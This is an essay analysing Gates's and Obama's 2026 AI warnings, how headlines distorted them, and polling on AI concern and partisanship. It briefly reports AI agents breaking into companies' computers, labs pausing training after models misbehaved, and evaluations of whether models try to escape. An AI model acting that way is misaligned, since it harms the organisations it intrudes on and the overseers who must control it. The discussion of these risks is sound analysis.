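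The fundraiser remarks partly support Sargent's criticism. Obama suggested a plan for safety, a plan for children and some thought about where job losses would fall. A party could have proposed a similar list for social media or a new kind of factory. If AI may soon do most human work or escape human control, voters face a larger question about who will hold power, and a list of policies doesn't convey that.

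However, politicians have good reasons to keep the argument narrow. Voters can judge whether a job centre or an age check works, but almost none can judge a claim about superintelligence. To "dramatize" the stakes may make the argument more persuasive, but it does not make the stakes any more certain. Democrats who followed the advice carelessly would give Trump a better reason to call them alarmists.

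People who expect AI to cause human extinction could make the more basic complaint that talk of jobs and terrorists distracts from the main danger. Jacob Coxon's resignation statement contains the premises of this complaint, though it was not about Gates or Obama. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (a phrase Osmonbekov quoted) and wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger." Anyone who believes this has reason to worry about how politicians spend their limited time. Congress could pass a law requiring companies to watch their customers for terrorists, and the public might think the problem was solved while the companies kept building superintelligence.

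The complaint best fits *Meet the Press*, where Gates said the urgent problem was bad people using AI, not AI acting on its own. It fits his December letter less well, since the safety evaluations he proposed there would also cover loss of control. Many measures help with both dangers. For example, an outside evaluator with access to a model can test whether it helps with viruses and whether it tries to escape. But some of the other proposals are a distraction. Age checks on chatbots may be a good idea, but they would do nothing about superintelligence.

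### Do the warnings serve Gates or the industry?

Cliff Potts, who edits a small news site in the Philippines, made the most detailed objection to Gates as a messenger. In WPS News' *Bill Gates Is Warning Us About AI* (2026), he found it ironic that Gates would worry about American workers. Gates told Congress in 2007 that he favoured almost unlimited access to highly skilled foreign workers, when the law capped the main type of visa at 65,000 a year. Critics said companies used these visas to hold down programmers' pay. Microsoft also acknowledged in 2003 that it had moved some technical support and development work to India to cut costs.

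Potts drew a weaker conclusion from this history than his headline might suggest. He called some of Gates's concerns legitimate and acknowledged that Gates may have changed his mind and that AI may threaten workers in a way that immigration and outsourcing did not. He also raised the possibility that Gates was calling for restraint because AI had proved less profitable than Gates had expected, but said there was no evidence for this.

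Gates's two positions are easier to reconcile than Potts implied. In 2007 Gates argued that companies could not find enough skilled people, and in 2026 he argues that they will soon need far fewer. Both claims could be true, since he made them nineteen years apart. Potts has good reason to ask whether Gates would side with workers if it cost employers money, but Gates's proposed tax on AI use would cost them money. The visa history also has no bearing on whether AI can help a terrorist.

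A broader version of the objection is that warnings about AI advertise it. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued that people who predict salvation and people who predict doom both make AI seem more powerful than it is. An investor who hears that a program could kill a billion people may conclude that it could also replace many workers. Separately, David Sacks, Trump's adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to obtain regulations that would hurt its smaller rivals. Gates has since endorsed proposals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so the accusation applies indirectly to him.

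Gates thinks the industry's incentives work the other way, with companies suppressing frightening talk because it is bad for business. He told Weise that executives who worry in private now say to each other, "Hey, man, don't say that", because it could spoil "the next trillion dollars we're trying to raise". After Weise mentioned that Amodei had run into trouble over his warnings, Gates also complained that people were attacking "the person who's the most open about the downsides".

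Later events support half of Gates's claim. Less than three weeks after the interview appeared, Amodei called for slower development, and Sam Altman and Musk agreed. The executives were evidently concerned enough to say so, but they did not hide their concern for long, and there is no sign that it stopped investors from funding them. A little fear probably helps a company sell AI, because customers think its model is powerful, but too much would probably hurt the company, because Congress could ban the model.

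Sacks's suspicion is more plausible for some of Gates's proposals than for others. Gates's proposed limits on open-weight models would help companies that keep their models closed, including OpenAI, in which Microsoft has a large stake. But his proposed tax on AI use would fall heavily on both OpenAI and Microsoft, so he would be unlikely to suggest it if he were mainly protecting Microsoft.

Gates has been fairly open about his own position, conceding to Weise that his wealth and his years as Microsoft's aggressive chief executive might make him a flawed messenger. A federal court found in 2000 that Microsoft had repeatedly abused its monopoly while he was in charge. He argued that he was still well placed to speak because he is an industry insider who no longer has to make a profit for a company. He left Microsoft's board in 2020, but Weise's article does not mention whether he still owns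 shares in the company. Microsoft remains entitled to a share of OpenAI's revenue, as WPS News pointed out, so he would have answered better by clearly stating his holdings than by making a general admission.

The New York Times, which interviewed him, also has an interest in the subject. It is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and disclosed the lawsuit at the end of the article.

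### Who thought they were reasonable?

Defenders of the two men mostly defended only part of what they said. Bryan Alexander, who writes about AI and universities, told his readers three days after the August essay that none of Gates's hopes and fears would surprise them. That counts against the charge that Gates exaggerated, because it suggests that informed people already had the same worries. Alexander also saw "an intuitive sense" in reserving some jobs for people. He was more cautious about Gates himself, writing that "if we take him at his word", Gates was leading "a one-person campaign for humanity to take AI seriously".

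The computer scientist Oren Etzioni agreed with Gates that AI is harming young workers, and Sargent agreed with the Democrats' general position but criticised how they argued for it. None of these commentators defended the figure of a billion deaths. Alexander wrote a month before Gates used it, and Etzioni was discussing jobs.

In his own defence, Gates told Weise, "I don't like bringing bad news to people," and said he did not enjoy warning that innovation "may be a net negative". His reluctance is believable because he made his fortune from software and has spent decades promoting new technology. It makes him more likely to be sincere, but he could still be exaggerating.

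A better defence of both men is that ignoring a correct warning could do far more harm than heeding a mistaken one. If governments listen and the men are wrong, companies will have spent money on unnecessary tests and some useful products will arrive late, but a great many people could die if the men are right and nobody listens. It can therefore be sensible to warn about a danger that will probably never happen, just as it is sensible to fit a smoke alarm in a house that will probably never catch fire. On its own, though, this argument would justify any warning about a large enough disaster, so the speaker also needs some reason to think the disaster is more than barely possible.

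### What the headlines left out

Many people saw these warnings only in headlines, but Gates qualified his remark about a billion deaths in three ways. He said that AI was "powerful enough" to cause them, without predicting that it would. He said that "people with ill intent" would do the killing, and he thought some of humanity would probably survive.

The Stochastic Parrot, a site that uses AI models to compare news coverage, reported that all 27 items it examined gave the same figure of a billion. The main difference it found in the quotation was that Fox News kept the words "you know" and The Hill cut them. The change is small, though the words show that Gates was speaking off the cuff. Headlines elsewhere departed further from what he said. TMZ's *Bill Gates Says A.I. Could Kill At Least A Billion People* (2026) turned his figure into a minimum, and Bolt's headline on Townhall made it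 "billions". The News International ran a reassuring headline on the same interview, *AI won’t wipe out humanity, Bill Gates says* (2026).

| Source | Deaths | Who or what causes them |
|---|---|---|
| Gates's words | "A billion" | "People with ill intent" using AI |
| Headline in Scribner | "A billion" | AI |
| Headline in Kornick | "A billion", if AI goes "unchecked" | AI |
| Headline in Osmonbekov | "A billion" | AI "in the wrong hands" |
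| Headline in TMZ | "At least a billion" | AI |
| Headline in Bolt | "Billions" | AI |
| Headline in The News International | Not everyone | AI |

Changing "a billion" to "billions" at least doubles the number, but leaving out the people who would use the technology is more misleading. Of these six headlines, only Osmonbekov's mentions them. A reader of the others could easily imagine machines turning on humanity, a danger Gates said was less urgent. Scribner's opening sentence, which had Gates foreseeing that AI "wipes out humanity", made the same mistake more explicitly. The News International went too far in the other direction by turning "pretty hard" into "won't". Its article also attributed a warning about extinction to "anthropologists", presumably meaning researchers at Anthropic.

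ABC News made a similar slip with Gates's essay. Gates wrote that the transition to AI would be "one of the most turbulent times in human history". The article's first sentence quoted this as "most turbulent time in human history", which ranks it above the world wars and the Black Death, though his actual words appeared a few paragraphs later. The article also said that Gates was "hitting the panic button", while its headline said only that he "diagnoses problems".

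Obama hedged his warning at the fundraiser three times. He said that AI, "if we don't get on top of it, I think can be dangerous", according to the partial transcript quoted by Reuters. The first hedge matters most because it presents the danger as avoidable. Raw Story's headline dropped all three hedges, kept only the word "dangerous" and applied it to an unnamed "development", so readers had to open the article to learn that he meant AI.

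The News International's *Obama urges democrats to build AI plan before it's too late* (2026) added a deadline that Obama had not given. Its text also has him telling donors that AI was moving "too fast", where the transcript has "very fast", which turns a description into a complaint. The article did keep the condition, warning of what could happen without stronger oversight. Reuters wrote that Obama "voices caution", which is about right, while Sargent's headline called the warning "harsh".

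These differences explain some of the disagreement over tone. Someone who read that AI could kill at least a billion people, or that Obama wanted action before it was too late, had good reason to think both men were alarmists. Judging them fairly requires going back to their original statements.

### A test of alarmism

Four questions help to separate an alarmist warning from a merely alarming one: whether the speaker says how likely the harm is, whether he says when it might happen, whether he offers evidence, and whether he asks for a remedy in proportion to the danger. Larger claims need better answers. A sharp bend is reason enough to call a road dangerous, but a prediction of a thousand deaths on it should come with figures.

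Probability matters most when the possible death toll is very large. If the chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a billion people is one in a million each year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, fewer than road accidents cause worldwide in a day. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected toll is 10 million a year, about as many as cancer kills. Gates's words on *Meet the Press* are equally consistent with both probabilities, but the danger would deserve some attention from specialists at the lower one and might well be the world's top priority, as he says it is, at the higher one.

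| Statement | Probability | Date | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama at the fundraiser, 10 September | None; AI "can be" dangerous | None | The speed of private development | A public conversation and a party plan |
| Obama's post, 14 September | None; rejects certainty of doom or utopia | None | The labs' own agreement to slow down | Laws, without details |
| Gates's essay, 26 August | No figure | About a decade for the main changes to work | A study of young workers, and comparisons with past technologies | New institutions, new taxes and reserved jobs |
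| Gates on *Meet the Press*, 27 September | No figure | Now | None in the passages that news reports quoted | Safety laws, monitoring and records |

Gates's essay is the most measured of the statements. He explained why he expects jobs to disappear, gave a rough timetable and linked to a study that readers can check. He asked for a great deal, including an international organisation unlike any other, but this was in proportion to the changes he predicted. He also listed questions he could not answer about his own proposal for reserved jobs, which alarmists seldom do. The essay is weaker on loss of control, where he warned that AI could begin to act against people's interests but gave no date. His claim that dealing with AI should be the world's top priority also needed a comparison with war, poverty and disease. He was well placed to make one, since his foundation has spent 25 years deciding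 which diseases to fight first.

On television a month later, he gave a figure of a billion deaths with nothing to support it. The published evidence on AI and biological weapons doesn't support a number anywhere near that high. He also said, as Osmonbekov reported, that "no one thinks self-regulation is enough", shortly before Trump praised the industry for policing itself.

However, the remedy Gates proposed is oddly modest for an alarmist. He asked for laws, monitoring and better records, but if he thought a billion people were likely to die soon, he would presumably want the dangerous models switched off. If he does think the disaster is likely, he asked for too little. It seems more probable that he thinks it is unlikely, given how practical the rest of his advice was, but then he should have said so.

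Television allows little time for qualifications, which partly excuses him, but "I don't know how likely this is" takes only a few seconds to say. He had plenty of time in the podcast interview with Ezra Klein, and he used it to make an even stronger claim about what terrorists can already do. He was more careful again in his December letter to Congress. His most alarmist statements all come from a few days of interviews at the end of September, and the two texts he wrote and could revise are much better.

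Neither of Obama's statements was alarmist. He too gave no probability or date for the danger, but he needed them less. "Dangerous" is a modest word for a technology that had already broken into other companies' computers, and he asked only for a public conversation. Four days later he used stronger language. News reports quoted his post as saying that AI could lead to "catastrophe", and he now wanted laws. The stronger remedy matched the greater danger he described, and he had new evidence, since companies that stand to earn a fortune from AI had just agreed that they should slow down.

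Obama's statements pass the test, but that does not make them more useful than Gates's, because a speaker can also pass by claiming very little. Saying that AI has risks and that governments should think about them, for example, is not alarmist, but it gives governments little to act on. An official deciding how much to spend on retraining would learn more from Gates's essay, even after discounting some of it, than from everything Obama said in September.

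Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade is more frightening than Gates's warnings and more exact. The evidence for it is weak, but other people can at least dispute the number.

The same questions apply to people who say there is nothing to fear. Trump said critics were "bringing up things that won't happen," which implies a probability of zero. He offered no evidence, in a month when OpenAI and Anthropic had both interrupted training because their models had done things they were not supposed to do.

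## Did the statements change opinion or policy?

Nobody has traced a change in American law to Gates or Obama, and the available polls do not show that either man changed many minds. Democrats were working on AI before Obama urged them to, and most Americans already wanted tighter control of it. Gates's letter to Congress is too recent to have had results.

### What Democrats did

Obama made his most direct request to Hakeem Jeffries. On 14 September, four days after the fundraiser, Jeffries told reporters at the Capitol that Congress needed to regulate AI. But Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown two days earlier, and reporters would probably have asked Jeffries about AI anyway.

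House Democrats were already working on the plan Obama wanted, through an AI commission that Jeffries had set up in December 2025. *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* (Goldstein, 2026) reported that industry-backed political groups had given outsized support to members of the commission, apparently to influence the plan. Other Democrats had also started early. *Rising Democrats back new Big Tech proposal for Project 2029* (Hallas, 2026) reported that Senator Cory Booker endorsed a technology plan in June that emphasized children. The plan came from Project 2029, whose leader has ties to both Obama and Joe Biden.

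AI was an issue in the autumn campaign, but often the issue was data centres, which voters could see being built near their homes. Associated Press' *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) described candidates of both parties distancing themselves from data centres. The plan Obama had sketched focused instead on safety, children and jobs, and local anger about electricity bills is enough to explain the candidates' position without his influence.

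Two months after Obama asked Democrats to make AI a central priority, it does not look like one, though at least one Democratic group has taken it up. On 13 November, after the election, ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reported an effort to find answers to voters' concerns about AI before the 2028 presidential race, which is close to what Obama had asked for. On the same day, at a conference in Denver, Jeffries set out his commitments for the new Congress. *The Jeffries Agenda*, from the supporters' site Black Power War Room, sorts them under six headings: living costs, health care, cleaning up Congress, oversight of the administration, immigration, and the war in Iran. AI is not one of the six, though the oversight section includes an investigation of Nvidia. Jeffries's own office did not write this list, and a party can pass a law on a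 subject that it doesn't campaign on.

Project Blueprint, which Obama promoted in September, does not appear to have published a plan or a draft bill. It may be too early to expect either, since Raw Story reported that Obama wanted Jeffries to be ready to act in 2027. The effect of his appeal can be better judged after the new House meets in January.

### How Congress and the White House responded

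Gates addressed his letter to a Congress that does not meet until 3 January, and the first reports on the letter do not mention a reply from any member. He wants seven steps taken within a hundred days, a period that will run until the middle of April.

Senators responded to Gates's television warning about a billion deaths. In Fox News' *GOP senators skeptical of Bill Gates’ ‘fearmongering’ AI warning* (2026), John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, called it "incredibly irresponsible". He worried that frightened voters would demand rules that helped a few large AI companies and shut out smaller ones. Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats, pointed out that some people in the industry had put the chance of human extinction, a worse outcome than Gates described, at 10 percent. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, used the question to attack Republicans for letting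 AI companies do as they liked.

None of the three said Gates had changed their mind. Cornyn repeated an argument that David Sacks had made against Anthropic a year earlier, and Warren has spent her career arguing for tighter regulation of large companies. Gates gave them an occasion to say what they would probably have said anyway, a small effect that still keeps the subject in the news.

No bill or government order is known to cite either man. The nearest thing to an official citation is Donald Trump's claim that Gates had taken his warning back, which was almost certainly wrong. Trump and six companies signed their voluntary safety accord on 29 September, two days after Gates appeared on *Meet the Press*, but the administration had begun to respond before the interview. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett was already expecting White House meetings on 13 September, according to the Associated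 Press.

On policy, the companies seem to have influenced Gates more than he influenced them. His December letter endorsed proposals that Amodei, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had already published. He may help those proposals by presenting them to people who distrust the companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that in September 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

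### What Americans thought before and after

The poll that journalists quoted most that autumn came from the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. From 24 to 28 September, they asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported on 8 October that 64 percent said it was too fast and 8 percent too slow. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, added that 27 percent thought the pace was about right, and that people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60.

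This poll, published in October, gives almost no evidence of how Gates's warning of a billion deaths affected opinion. News of the interview began to circulate on 25 September and the programme aired on the 27th, so many respondents had probably answered before they could have heard of it.

In a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September, 38 percent of Americans were very concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and another 35 percent were somewhat concerned. That combined 73 percent may include people who think extinction very unlikely but are still somewhat concerned that it is possible. Eighty-six percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Thirty percent wanted American AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to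 slow down.

These are large majorities, but a single poll cannot show a change in opinion. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023 how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov repeated the question on 20 November 2023, the figure was 43 percent. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a survey of 1,110 adults from around the start of December 2024 that used nearly the same wording and put the figure at 36 percent.

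Public concern did not rise between the two 2023 polls, even though Gates and hundreds of AI experts signed the one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction in that period and newspapers around the world reported it. The comparison is imperfect because the April poll came days after another well-publicised open letter, which may have raised its figure. But it suggests a prominent warning does not necessarily have a lasting effect on the public.

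Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September 2026 whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives. In September, 53 percent said more harm and 34 percent more good, "little changed" from March. Between the two polls, Gates published his essay, Obama spoke twice, a researcher resigned with a warning about extinction, and AI agents broke into real companies. Since the answers barely changed, neither man can have had much effect on them, unless something else was pushing opinion the other way. The question was only about daily life, though, so people may still have become more afraid of extinction.

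Americans were also pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs before Gates's August essay. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities.

The public also agrees with Gates that misuse is the greater worry. Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned, by 52 to 33 percent, about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents doing so by themselves. But Gates can't be credited with this view, because CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported the same ranking on 18 September, nine days before he explained it on *Meet the Press*.

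### Why the dates cannot settle it

Even a clear rise in concern during September would not show what caused it. The public learned of Obama's fundraiser remarks only on the 13th, within about a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei's call for a slowdown and Obama's post on X. A person who became worried then could have been reacting to any of these events, or to the summer's break-ins.

Britain is a rough comparison, since Obama's advice to Democrats had little to do with British politics. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry grew there after the same week's warnings. This suggests that news about AI itself was enough to raise concern, although Obama's words reached Britain too.

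Polls are also too imprecise to detect a modest effect. Suppose one in five American adults heard what Obama said, and one in ten of those became newly worried as a result. The share of adults who are worried would rise by 2 percentage points, or more than five million people. The AP-NORC poll has a margin of error of 2.9 points, and the margin for the difference between two polls of that size is about 4 points, so comparing two such polls could not reliably detect the rise.

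### What experiments suggest

Experiments avoid the problem of dates because researchers randomly choose who sees a message, then compare those people with those who did not. No published experiment seems to have tested Gates's or Obama's 2026 statements, but several have tested similar ones.

The closest study on this question is by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, who published three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in 2025. Some people read headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms, which counts against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems. The results also show that warnings can raise concern at least for the few minutes between reading a headline and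 answering a question, but outside an experiment people also see rebuttals and may forget the warnings over the following weeks.

Warnings from experts change what people think experts believe more than they change what people believe themselves. A 2022 meta-analysis by Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments in which people learned that scientists agreed about climate change, vaccines or genetically modified food. The message raised people's estimates of how far scientists agreed by 0.55 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 71st percentile of those who had not seen it. It moved their own factual beliefs by only 0.12 standard deviations, enough to reach about the 55th percentile. The effect might be smaller still for AI, because AI researchers agree less about extinction than climate scientists do about warming.

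Fame may not make up for a lack of expertise. Ahmad Abu-Akel and colleagues showed 12,194 people in six countries a message about social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic and varied who it came from. People were most willing to share it when it came from the immunologist Anthony Fauci, and less willing when it came from the actor Tom Hanks or the celebrity Kim Kardashian. Gates falls somewhere between expert and celebrity, since he knows software well and is also very famous.

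A politician's endorsement can backfire. During the 2008 presidential campaign, Stephen Nicholson told some people that Obama or his opponent, John McCain, supported a policy. In "Polarizing Cues" (2012), he reported that a leader's support did not win over the leader's own party but turned the other party's voters against the policy. If the result still holds, Obama may have made Republicans less willing to support AI regulation.

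Sophia Pink and colleagues found in 2021 that Republicans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine depended partly on who endorsed it. They showed 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans an endorsement by Trump, one by Biden, or neutral material. Those who saw Trump's endorsement were 5.7 percent more willing to be vaccinated than the neutral group and 7 percent more willing than those who saw Biden's. People who saw Biden's endorsement became less inclined to encourage others to get the vaccine. By the same logic, a Republican such as Steve Bannon, who also wants stronger safeguards on AI, could persuade more Republican voters than Obama. Gates may also have trouble persuading them, despite addressing both parties, because he reportedly gave about $50 million to a group that supported Kamala Harris in 2024.

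Some observers expect events to matter more than anyone's statements. In a discussion of a poll taken before Gates's August essay, The Argument quoted Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who worried that it would take "a crisis" to make voters care more about AI. According to Fried, Gates said in December that he hoped AI-related cyberattacks would get the country to "wake up".

### Has AI become a party issue?

Democrats are now clearly more worried about AI than Republicans, but the gap appeared before Obama spoke. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking surveyed Americans about 16 possible concerns and found that political views had no statistically significant effect on how worried people were overall. A later YouGov survey, from before August 2026, found that 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race.

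Two more results come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The questions differ, and two of the table's rows compare liberals with conservatives, so the gaps in the table are not a single trend.

| Poll | What people said | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives |
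|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) |
| YouGov, before August 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end humanity | 46% | 37% |
| YouGov, 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) |
| YouGov, 18 to 21 September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| Labow, 24 to 28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

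The two polls on AI ending humanity are the most useful because they used the same question. Over three years, liberals became much more worried, while conservatives hardly changed. This differs from Nicholson's experiments, in which a leader's endorsement made the other side less supportive. If Obama had caused a strong backlash, conservative concern should have fallen. But it might have risen without him, and Trump's dismissals could equally have held it down.

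All these polls date from September or earlier, so they cannot show whether the gap widened later in the autumn. In them, the parties disagree less about what the government should do. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority, with similar shares in both parties. Protecting workers was about as popular, but the parties differed more over protecting the environment and competing with China.

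In late September, 23 percent of adults trusted Democrats more than Republicans to handle AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. While 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI and 67 percent disapproved, people who disliked his approach had not generally concluded that Democrats would do better. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who was frustrated by Trump's opposition to regulation, told Ortutay and Sanders that she did not think Democrats would do better either and would wait until she saw "anything coming from anyone".
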